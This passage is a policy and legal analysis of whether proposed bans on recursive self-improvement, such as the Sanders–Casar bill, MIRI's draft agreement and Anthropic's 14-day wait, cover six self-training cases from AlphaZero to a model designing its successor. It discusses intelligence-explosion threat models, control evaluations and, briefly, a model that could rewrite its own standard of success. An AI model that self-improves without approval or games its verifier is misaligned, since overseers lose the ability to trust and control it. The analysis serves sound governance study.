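In all six cases, people start the process and can stop it. Cases 1 to 5 are self-training loops. Case 6 may not be one, because the successor might never train on the older model's outputs. It is still the closest of the six to recursive self-improvement.

### Rules against AI that improves AI

*A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, includes the condition "No AIs improving other AIs". Taken literally, this would forbid STaR's training on arithmetic but arguably allow a frontier model to train on tasks it wrote itself, which is very unlikely to be the intention. In STaR, a fine-tuned model writes solutions and the original model trains on them, so one set of weights improves another. In case 5, a single model can write the tasks, solve them and keep training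 on the results, so there may be no "other" AI. A regulator could bring case 5 under the condition by treating each new version of a model as another AI, but then the condition might cover all six cases.

In an online discussion of the plan, one of its authors explained that the condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. This exempts most ordinary software, including the self-improving compiler in Yudkowsky's example, but none of the six cases, because all six models were trained and training is a form of mathematical optimisation. Another participant asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT. It would, but the condition restricts only what such systems do to other AI.

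The meaning of "improving" matters more. The plan's executive summary mentions neither self-play nor synthetic data (training material that a model wrote), so it doesn't settle whether one model improves another by giving it examples to learn from. If that counts as improving, the condition could cover every self-training loop. If "improving" means designing or programming another system, the condition covers only case 6.

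AI scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed a red line against systems that improve themselves without human approval. None of the six cases as described crosses it, because people approved the training in each. Case 6 would cross it if the model began training its successor before anyone had approved. But it is unclear how much one approval can cover. AlphaZero updated its network continually without anyone approving each update. If approving the whole run is enough, a manager who tells a model to build its successor has approved whatever the model comes up with, including changes that no person has understood.

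According to Stan, Ro Khanna's planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, would explicitly ban models that recursively self-improve, along with models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The bill's exact wording is not public. Stan had not seen it and relays CNBC's report of a summary Khanna gave the broadcaster.

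If "recursively" means round after round, the first part fits cases 1 to 5. If it means that each gain speeds up the next, the first part fits only case 6, and perhaps not even that while people still do much of the work. If the final text also bans kinds of model instead of kinds of training, a developer could argue that the chess program never improved itself, because the finished program does not change while it plays and a program that people wrote changed its weights during training. The part about objectives and shutdown controls probably covers none of the six cases. Even in case 6, the model shapes its successor's objectives, not its own.

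Cases 4, 5 and 6 would probably come under the bill anyway, because the agency would license the training and deployment of AI models, with a focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A frontier developer might therefore need a licence for case 4 whether or not the loop counts as self-improvement.

Campaigners took a looser approach during the United Nations General Assembly in September. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published with CeSIA and The Future Society, urges governments to "Limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". It also refers to "AI that improves itself", but defines neither phrase. Its signatories object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to use those limits to establish "a common, independently verified threshold".

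Which cases the statement covers therefore depends on a threshold that governments have yet to choose. If they started from Anthropic's, which concerns the overall speed of AI progress, the threshold would not classify individual training runs. A company could do what case 6 describes and stay below it if the model designed training no faster or better than the company's staff would have. Cases 1 to 3 would matter only if they sped up frontier research.

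### "AI that can train itself"

Khanna explained more plainly what he wants to ban on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 27 September. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, he was talking about a different bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which he supports. He said it would target recursive self-improving AI, which he described as "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and "AI that can train itself". He added that this was "something we don't have the capability to do right now".

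Read literally, "AI that can train itself" fits cases 1 to 5, since the model in each case produces the material it learns from. Case 3 is the weakest fit, because customers' ratings decide which replies the model learns from. Khanna must have meant something narrower, though. If he had meant loops like these, his other remark would be wrong by about nine years, since AlphaZero appeared in 2017. Companies were also routinely using case 4 by the time he spoke.

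Khanna's first description, of AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings", may mean that people no longer write the training code, decide what counts as success or start the run. People still do all three in cases 1 to 5, so none of those would qualify. Case 6 comes closer because the model takes over the design and the code, but people still start the work and can stop it. On this reading, Khanna's two remarks are consistent with each other and with Amodei, who wrote two months later that models could not yet build their successors without people.

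Others describe recursive self-improvement in similar terms. Casar told reporters that the bill targets it, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes it as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Parekh (2026) divides the development of AI into three stages in *AI*, a newsletter post. In the first, people do the research with help from AI; in the second, AI does most of it under supervision; and in the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no human in the loop. He uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the third stage and thinks the industry is in the second.

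The narrow meaning avoids banning chess programs, but it makes the ban depend on whether people are involved. If a model planned and coded 99% of its successor's training and an engineer did the rest, the ban would not apply, even though the process might differ only slightly from full automation. A law would have to specify how much human involvement, and what kind, is enough to avoid the ban.

Khanna's later remarks do not settle the matter. At a hearing in December he recalled his principles for a treaty between the United States and China, including "a global pause on RSI". IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that he explained the abbreviation as recursive self-improvement, or self-improving AI. He thus treated the two phrases as equivalent, although a chess program can be self-improving without being recursively self-improving. If Congress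 enacted a phrase like "AI that can train itself", courts would start from those words and would probably give much less weight to what a supporter once said about present technology.

### Limits on computing power

Khanna was discussing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, the day ABC News published *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill's two main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development.

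Whether the pause covers a model depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train it. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one.

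This rule applies regardless of the source of the training material. During the pause, it forbids cases 4 and 5 if the model is above the threshold, but it also forbids training the same model on textbooks. Cases 1 and 2 are far below the threshold. Case 3 depends on which model the firm started with. The firm can carry on if it fine-tunes a small open model, but it has to stop if it pays a frontier developer to fine-tune one of the developer's largest models, even if the firm's staff wrote every reply by hand. The Standard reports that people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

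DeepSeek-R1, a well-known example of case 4, is below the House bill's threshold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that it took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is 40% of the threshold. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. The pause would therefore not have stopped DeepSeek from training R1, although it could stop a company from making a small correction to a larger model.

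Self-training also makes it unclear which computation a ban should count. If "computing power used in training" means only the 64 chips that updated AlphaZero's weights, and not the 5,000 that generated its games, the count leaves out most of the computation. The same question arises for R1, which had to write many long solutions before each update. A drafter could settle it by stating that computation used to produce training data counts too.

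The bill could also limit the model in case 6 even if the successor it designed was small. In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The Standard reports that it would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* similarly describes restrictions on dangerous capabilities associated with superintelligence. But Casar's phrase "instead of humans" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would cover a model that writes the training code while engineers make the main decisions.

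The permanent ban covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or that is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. A chess program exceeds people in only one domain, so this part of the bill doesn't cover it. Whether the ban covers a frontier model depends on the model's abilities, not on how it acquired them.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, had a wider definition. It included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The reference to modification matters for self-training because a short run of reinforcement learning can make a base model reliable at problems it previously solved only occasionally. If such a run counts as an easy modification, the wider definition could have banned a base model for what it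 would become after training. The summary does not mention self-improvement or fine-tuning, so Khanna and Casar's emphasis on recursive self-improvement came from elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement with much lower limits. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Smaller runs would need neither. R1 is four times over the upper limit, and current frontier models exceed it by more, so cases 4 and 5 would be prohibited. Case 6 would be too if the successor is another frontier model.

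The lower limit is close to the amount of computation used in cases 1 and 2. The 5,000 chips that played AlphaZero's games were each rated at 92 trillion operations per second. At full speed for nine hours, they would have performed about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. These were integer operations, which the House bill explicitly counts, but a limit on floating-point operations (calculations with decimal fractions) might not cover them. A hobbyist's chess program would need far less computation and would fall outside the agreement whether or not integer operations count.

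For case 2, suppose the model has six billion weights and learned from 400 billion tokens in pretraining. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, which gives

$$6 \times (6 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{22}.$$

STaR's fine-tuning adds only a tiny fraction to this, so it needs approval only if it counts towards the model's total rather than as a new run. Scher and colleagues measure scale as total training computation, which favours counting it towards the total. Case 3 raises the same question with higher stakes. A firm might want to fine-tune gpt-oss-120B, an open model that took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. That is forbidden if the original training counts. The agreement is meant to preserve access to current AI, but this need not include permission to train it further.

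Scher and colleagues would also restrict "research that contributes to frontier AI development", because better algorithms can produce more capable models without more computing power. This restriction would treat inventing a self-training method differently from using one. A teacher could use STaR to make an arithmetic tutor, but a researcher who developed a more efficient version of STaR might be breaking the law. The restriction also gives the agreement a second basis for covering case 6, because designing a frontier model's training is research of this kind. One of the agreement's stated aims is to stop AI progress before models can automate AI research.

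### A waiting period for new models

Amodei would let AI help build its successors, but only after a delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Parekh adds that the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that a "significantly more capable" model would trigger the wait.

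Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at developing future ones. Parekh notes that safety and security work can still use the model, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times reports that the delay could get longer over time.

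Both versions cover case 6, but only until the wait ends, after which the model can design its successor's training. How much difference the wait makes depends on how often new models arrive. If a company finished one every 120 days (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research 12% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out 50% to 75% of the time. Meanwhile, the company's researchers could keep using the previous model, since the wait applies only to the new one.

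The wait also covers much more than the fully automated process in its name. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the next model's training code is using it to develop a successor. The rule as reported would delay this, even though it is everyday assistance and well short of case 6.

Cases 1 to 3 are outside the waiting period because they do not involve frontier models. Cases 4 and 5 also seem to be outside it, because the model writes its solutions during its own training and the waiting period starts only when that training is finished. A frontier model could therefore go through many rounds of self-training without waiting.

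The boundary is harder to find when a loop restarts from an earlier model. R1's base model, for example, learned from filtered solutions that an intermediate version had written. Although the steps are the same either way, DeepSeek would have had to wait before collecting those solutions if the intermediate version counts as a finished model and R1 as its successor, but not if it counts as an unfinished R1.

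The two versions may also differ over a model that writes training data for its successor. The proposed law applies to using a new model to develop a better one, which should include having it write problems or solutions. Anthropic's rule applies to "research", and a company could describe generating a million solutions by an established method as production rather than research. Both wordings are journalists' and commentators' paraphrases, though, and an actual law would need more precise terms.

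Other parts of Amodei's framework would cover cases 4 and 5. Developers would have to assess the risks every time a frontier model started training. According to Parekh, government testers or licensed third parties could block internal training as well as releases. These requirements depend on how dangerous the model might be and would apply equally to a model that learned only from human writing.

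### The cases compared

In the table, "yes" means the proposal would forbid or delay the training described. The entries for Khanna's bill and the two waiting periods are based on published summaries.

| Proposal | 1. Chess self-play | 2. Arithmetic by STaR | 3. Customer service | 4. Frontier model, checkable tasks | 5. Frontier model that also writes the tasks | 6. Model that designs its successor's training |
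|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Beijing red line | Only without approval | Only without approval | Only without approval | Only without approval | Only without approval | Only without approval |
| MIRI draft agreement | No, but may need approval | No, but may need approval | Depends on the base model and the method of counting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
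| Sanders–Casar pause | No | No | Only if the base model is above $10^{25}$ | Yes, above $10^{25}$ | Yes, above $10^{25}$ | Yes |
| Khanna's planned bill | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but may need a licence | Unclear, but may need a licence | Probably |
| Amodei's proposed law | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, for 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own rule | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, for 14 days |
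| Civil society statement | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold |

Only the two proposals based on computing power clearly forbid cases 4 and 5, and they do so because the models are large. No proposal clearly forbids a loop on the ground that the model learns from its own outputs. Some entries are unclear because the proposals use general words such as "improving" and "recursively", which could cover every self-training loop or almost none.

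### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

The Sanders–Casar bill has not become law. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Tom's Guide describes the bill as still in committee. Casar promoted it again on 30 November, in response to Amodei's essay. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original supporters, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day, according to The Standard.

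Khanna does not appear to have introduced his own bill by 4 December, when he conceded at the hearing on competition with China that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" with Donald Trump as president. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Amodei's 60 to 90 days are part of what he calls an early outline of possible legislation.

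Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only one of these rules that a frontier developer has put into practice. It binds no other company, and Anthropic can change or drop it.

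## The argument that these loops are the central case for a ban

It is unclear whether the wording of the current proposals covers self-training loops. Someone could still argue that these loops are exactly what a ban on self-improving AI is meant to stop, since AlphaZero and R1-Zero became very good at their tasks without anyone showing them how. This is a stronger claim than saying that a ban's wording covers the loops, because a rule can cover cases that its writers did not have in mind.

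### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but people could argue about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart thought people could communicate through rules only if the general words had a "standard instance" that nobody doubts. He distinguished this settled core from a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Logic alone can't decide those cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them, partly by asking what the law ought to be.

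Hart was answering the American legal realists, who stressed how little rules settle in advance. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought many realists had focused on difficult appeals and underestimated how often a rule is easy to apply.

The choice of standard example matters because people can judge doubtful cases by comparing them with it. If AlphaZero were the standard example of self-improving AI, a regulator would ask how closely a new system resembles AlphaZero, and a language model that trains on problems whose solutions can be checked would look similar. If the standard example were a model that designs its successor, the same language model would be a borderline case.

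Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that the meaning of a single word cannot fix the core. He gave the example of local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck is a vehicle in any ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller argued that a noisy car seems an easy case only because excluding it would serve any likely purpose of the rule, whether quiet or safety.

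Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations, and two men on trial for breaking it. The first was waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., sitting upright and snoring gently, when an officer arrested him. The second had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but was arrested before he fell asleep. Only the first man was asleep, but the law was meant to stop people like the second. The wording of a ban on self-improving AI could likewise fail to match its purpose.

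| Rule | Case | Fits the words | Fits the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sleeping in the station | Snoring passenger | Yes | No |
| No sleeping in the station | Man with a blanket, still awake | No | Yes |
| No self-improving AI | AlphaZero | Yes | Disputed |
| No self-improving AI | Frontier model that designs its successor | Disputed, since the successor is another model | Yes |

### The argument in four steps

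This section builds the argument that self-training loops are the central case for a ban by joining claims that different people have made separately. None of the campaigners, lawmakers and researchers named so far has made the whole argument.

1. A ban on self-improvement aims to prevent growth in AI capability that people neither supply nor pace.
2. In a self-training loop, the training examples come from the model and a mechanical check.
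3. Loops of this kind have surpassed the best human players, and they can do so within days or even hours.
4. They are therefore the clearest existing instance of what the ban is for.

The conclusion is easier to defend because it covers only existing forms of self-improvement. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without people. Self-training loops might therefore be the clearest example now, even if fully automated research would be a clearer one later.

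### What the ban is for

Supporters of limits often describe their aims in terms of human control and pace. *A Narrow Path* says feedback between AIs should "remain slow and supervisable", as quoted by starship006 (2024), a pseudonymous blogger who criticised it. In a post reproduced by Common Dreams, Amodei said his speed limit was meant to keep people in the loop. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026).

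An online post, *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, comes closest to the first premise. It proposes restricting AI that can change its own behaviour, for instance by improving itself, without a training process that has a person in the loop. The post compares such AI to a nuclear "dead hand", a device that can launch missiles with no final human decision. The comparison applies equally to an AI that does research and one that plays chess.

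Many researchers would reject the premise because they think the danger comes from automated research. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler argued that automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tries to estimate whether such an explosion would happen by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind those improvements has to grow. The software probably improves faster, which means an $r$ above 1 in the growth model described earlier, so AI that improves AI software could overcome the growing difficulty of new discoveries. The first systems able to automate AI development completely could then produce far better ones within months, even without more chips. AlphaZero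 doesn't count in this calculation because it contributes nothing to research.

Companies have described the problem in the same way. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* discusses an open letter, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, about pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The post identifies three claims in the letter, none of which concerns where a model's training examples come from: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow it down is a good response.

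*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives a precise version of the objection. Let $L$ be a learner, $J$ its score and $P$ a training procedure. A learner improves its behaviour if

$$J(L') > J(L),$$

where $L'$ is the learner after the change. To compare two procedures, researchers run each from the same starting learner $L_0$ with the same resources. The new procedure $P'$ is better only if

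$$J(P'(L_0)) > J(P(L_0)).$$

AlphaZero's self-play easily meets the first condition but not the second. If DeepMind had trained a new network with the same code after the run, it would have learned no faster than the first one.

A defender of the premise can point to a third condition from the same paper, which asks whether something left over from earlier training helps a later learner. If $A$ is the leftover material, this means

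$$J(P(L_0; A)) > J(P(L_0)).$$

R1's written solutions are a plausible example, since Qwen2.5-32B gained far more from them than a model of the same size gained from its own attempts. The two runs did not use matched resources, so they are not a strict test of the condition. A loop can therefore help produce better models without doing any research itself. It can also train a model to program, a skill needed for research.

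These are good reasons for a regulator to care about self-training, but they show that it contributes to the danger, not that it is the danger itself. Some legal systems punish people for carrying a crowbar with the intent to burgle a house, though that is not the clearest case of burglary. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement have "different risk profiles".

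Researchers don't always distinguish iterative policy improvement from recursive self-improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a paper by Hongyao Tang and colleagues whose title offers "one formal framework" for both. But two processes can share a formalism and differ greatly in risk, just as the same equation for exponential growth can describe a savings account and an epidemic.

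### Who supplies and paces the growth

The second premise is accurate but incomplete. R1-Zero generated all the solutions it learned from, and DeepSeek gave it no guidance on how to reason. Studying AlphaZero's training code would not teach someone how to play a good opening, because the program learned that from millions of games that no person supervised.

But the first premise is about growth in capability, and training examples are only one cause of that growth. People also chose the tasks, the verifiers and the code, and decided when to stop. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes that researchers report two numbers for any self-improvement result, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported from outside. R1-Zero's imports would include everything that DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from human text, as well as the problems and the answer keys.

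People also control the speed, mostly by deciding how many chips to use. With 50 chips playing the games instead of 5,000, AlphaZero's nine-hour chess run would have taken about 37 days, assuming the work divides evenly. A ban aimed at growth whose speed people cannot control would have little reason to start with AlphaZero.

A defender can reply that controlling a loop's speed is different from knowing what it will produce. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, so a supervisor who checked once a day would have missed the whole rise. KataGo's developer chose the game and the code but did not know about the weakness that another program later exploited.

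That is a fair point about oversight, but it applies to ordinary training too. Developers who pretrain a model on human text don't know in advance everything it will be able to do. Developers running a loop can also choose to check more often, and if they can halt and test it at any time, they keep a good deal of control. A 2015 report from the Future of Humanity Institute distinguished open-ended, unguided recursive improvement, which might lead to an unsafe agent, from a measured, repeatable form that could yield low-risk tools. AlphaZero's training was not recursive in this sense, but it was measured and repeatable.

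Human control is weaker when the model can influence the check. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2*, an observer inside a loop can't distinguish a more capable system from one that has adopted an easier definition of success, since both produce a higher score. A higher score is evidence of improvement only if the system can't rewrite the standard. AlphaZero couldn't change the rules of chess, and R1-Zero couldn't edit its answer keys. The self-rewarding model, which grades its own responses, is a better example of growth without human supervision, but its results were far more modest.

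### How far and how fast the loops go

AlphaZero is the best support for the third premise. Its rapid improvement also fits Yudkowsky's argument that very fast progress doesn't require a system to redesign itself. If a ban is meant to prevent sudden jumps past human ability, a loop that has already produced such a jump looks like an obvious target.

The main objection is that the jump depended on the game. *MetaRSI / RSI2* proposes a law that self-improvement can enter only domains where someone can check the results, and that capability determines only whether entering is worthwhile. The pattern agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that progress is "only as real as its verification", although "law" is too strong a word for a generalisation from recent experiments.

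Computers have also exceeded people at certain specialised tasks for decades, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division, and nobody proposes to ban it. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act fear a system that surpasses people across most domains.

A defender can reply that the checkable domains include programming and much of mathematics, which are a large part of AI research. More domains can also become checkable. *MetaRSI / RSI2* concludes that anyone who wants to extend self-improvement should build verifiers, and AI models can help build them. This reply is serious because it gives a reason to expect that loops that now work on competition problems will reach more consequential work.

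But a check also has to be fast, and many checks in AI research are slow. During its first run, AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second, each with a definite result. If testing a new design in a full-sized model takes a two-month training run, a researcher running one test at a time gets six results a year. More chips would allow more runs at once, and smaller experiments give earlier hints. Forethought nevertheless lists training time and the limited number of parallel experiments as the two major obstacles to an explosion in AI software, although it is not certain that they would prevent one.

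The second and third premises are also hard to combine because different loops support them. The loops that depend least on people, such as J-Zero, have produced gains of a few percentage points. AlphaZero's gains were very large, but it learned from a perfect verifier that people gave it. No published loop outside games is a strong example of both premises.

### Chess programs and reasoning models

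A ban that treated self-training as its central case would be both over-inclusive, covering cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive, missing cases within it.

A ban built around AlphaZero would have to outlaw chess programs. A court can excuse a borderline case because it differs too much from the standard one, as it might excuse roller skates from a ban on vehicles in the park, but it can't excuse the standard case on those grounds. Lawmakers would have to write an exception for the example they had used to explain the rule. No such exception would cover today's reasoning models. Developers routinely train these models with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so a ban would stop companies from training new ones this way, including models they use only to help with school mathematics.

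A comment on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* objects that a similar rule would be too broad, because most advanced process manufacturing uses closed-loop control with AI components. Neural networks estimate the state of an industrial process and predict how adjusting one variable will affect another, and the controller acts on the predictions. The post concedes that no system is truly open-loop, and that anyone can make a closed loop by joining two open ones. The manufacturing example is a weaker objection to a ban on self-training, since a controller can adjust a valve without changing its own weights. But it shows how easily a rule against feedback can cover machinery its supporters did not have in mind.

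Treating self-training as the central case also leaves too much out, which is the worse problem from the campaigners' point of view. Suppose a frontier model plans its successor's training, writes all the code and picks the best human-written books for the successor to learn from. This would be only an edge case, because no model learns from its own outputs. Yet it is much closer to what Good described in 1965 than a chess program is.

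The clearest existing example may be a poor guide to what lawmakers fear, even if a defender stresses the word "existing" and says that lawmakers have to use the examples they have. If a town expected its first cars next year, handcarts might be the clearest example of vehicles in its park today. It would be a mistake to write the park's vehicle rule around handcarts and then judge each car by how much it resembled one.

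### The critique of "No AIs improving other AIs"

*A Narrow Path* comes close to treating self-training as a clear case. Its executive summary leaves the question open, but according to starship006, the full plan forbids AIs from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". The plan exempts a coding assistant that writes trivial functions or corrects typos, but it covers a language model that trains itself by optimising parameters. If this account is accurate, R1-Zero's training is probably clearly covered, and much everyday help with coding is borderline.

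The condition's two stated aims are to prevent an "unmanageable and unforeseen intelligence explosion" and to stop a determined person from using AI to break through safety limits. These aims suggest a central case other than these loops, and Fuller might have said that the plan's wording and its purpose have different central cases.

starship006 doubts that anyone could apply the distinction between major and minor contributions. Programmers often let an assistant write the first version of a function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves, only more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant has to save before its contribution becomes major. starship006 would also call it trivial to write a function that tries out different training settings automatically, but a regulator might not. AI companies would push hard against any rule that hindered their basic research.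 The condition would therefore end up too restrictive to put into practice or too weak to be useful.

In the critique, starship006 also questions whether the condition is worth the burden. They consider the risk of an accidental explosion controversial, and think other measures would deal better with malicious users. A less burdensome plan might centre on control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them.

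One of the plan's authors answered this complaint by arguing that the condition covers only a small part of AI activity because it is limited to "found systems". But that definition still includes nearly every useful AI system. In chess, it would oddly include AlphaZero but exempt a program whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand.

The answer narrows the kinds of system that the condition covers but doesn't define a major role, so the complaint about vagueness still applies. But that complaint is mainly about coding assistance. A rule confined to self-training would depend on whether a program selects a model's outputs and trains the same model on them, which is usually easier to determine than whether an assistant's contribution was major. Someone who wanted a precise rule might therefore prefer self-training as the central case, even though it fits the purpose less well.

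### Accepting the breadth

Some people would not see the loss of new reasoning models as a flaw in the rule. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, defends a ban on research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms, which goes well beyond a ban on training. It argues that better algorithms might one day let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, and that the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would then be much more intrusive and fail sooner. The supplement estimates that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, but it gives no data for the figure. It also says nobody knows whether AI needs one more breakthrough or five before it can do AI research.

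On this view, stopping frontier companies from using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is part of a rule's purpose. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would already forbid such training runs because of their size, and the Sanders–Casar pause would forbid those above its own threshold. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar. None of these measures needs to outlaw chess programs. The MIRI agreement doesn't restrict the smallest training runs, so even its supporters could call a ban on a hobbyist's self-taught chess program too broad.

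Amodei opposes a ban this broad. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A self-improvement ban that halted most frontier training would be a serious mistake if he is right, but if the MIRI researchers are right, it would be a step in the right direction that still did not cover enough.

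Another reply, also constructed for this report, is that people who want frontier training to stop should call their proposal a training ban. Their reason for stopping it has little to do with where the examples come from, since they would consider an equally capable model just as dangerous if it had learned everything from textbooks. A ban on self-training would leave that model legal, and developers could easily keep going by training on solutions written by paid mathematicians or by another company's model. In the SEAL experiments, another model's material sometimes worked almost as well as the model's own.

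The name also affects what people think they are supporting. A voter who favours a ban on "AI that can train itself" may picture a machine that humans no longer direct, and may not want the government to stop a company from fine-tuning a model on checked arithmetic answers. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, as The Standard describes it, avoids this confusion by explicitly naming training.

Someone who wants a complete halt might still support a ban on self-training as a first step. R1-Zero gained most of its AIME accuracy from reinforcement learning, so banning the method could slow progress considerably. But that doesn't show that a model learning from its own correct answers is what a ban on self-improvement is meant to prevent.

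## Other places to draw the line, and whether a breach could be detected

Since a ban on self-training would miss some dangerous models, lawmakers may want to base the rule on something else. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, an online post about banning artificial general intelligence, argues that a ban has to name something an authority can establish before any harm occurs. Nobody could enforce a ban on AI that causes human extinction, because the proof would come too late. The post recommends limits like those on nuclear material, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Its examples for AI are the ability to replicate without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive systematically. It warns that policymakers left to themselves will choose limits on computing power, and that company lawyers will find ways around those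 limits.

The nuclear comparison supports limits on computing power better than the post suggests, since plutonium, like computing power, is an ingredient rather than an ability. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would also prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose computing power for their draft agreement because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing those abilities can block a release or further training, but it happens too late to stop the training run that created the model.

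### Six criteria and six cases

The table applies six possible criteria to the six cases used earlier to compare the proposed bans. "Yes" means that a ban based on that criterion alone would cover the case.

| Criterion | 1. Chess self-play | 2. Arithmetic by STaR | 3. Customer service | 4. Frontier model, checkable tasks | 5. Frontier model that also writes the tasks | 6. Model that designs its successor's training |
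|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works across many domains | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a lot of computing power | No | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the successor is large |
| Supplies its own tasks and verifier | No | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Runs rounds that nobody approved | Yes | Yes, if automated | No | Yes | Yes | No, if someone approves each successor |
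| Changes how its successor is trained | No | No | No | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Improves too fast on general tests | No | No | No | Depends on the pace | Depends on the pace | Depends on the pace |

A rule based on breadth would exempt the chess program, but it would cover general models whether or not they learn from their own outputs. It would also miss a narrow system that only designs better training algorithms. A developer could get round the rule by training several narrow specialists and combining them later. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a model of 1.7 billion weights in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy on mathematics and another on logic puzzles, then trained a fresh copy on the responses both had written. The fresh copy closely matched each specialist in that specialist's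 field. A regulator could still object to the combined model, but only after the developer had finished the expensive part of the work.

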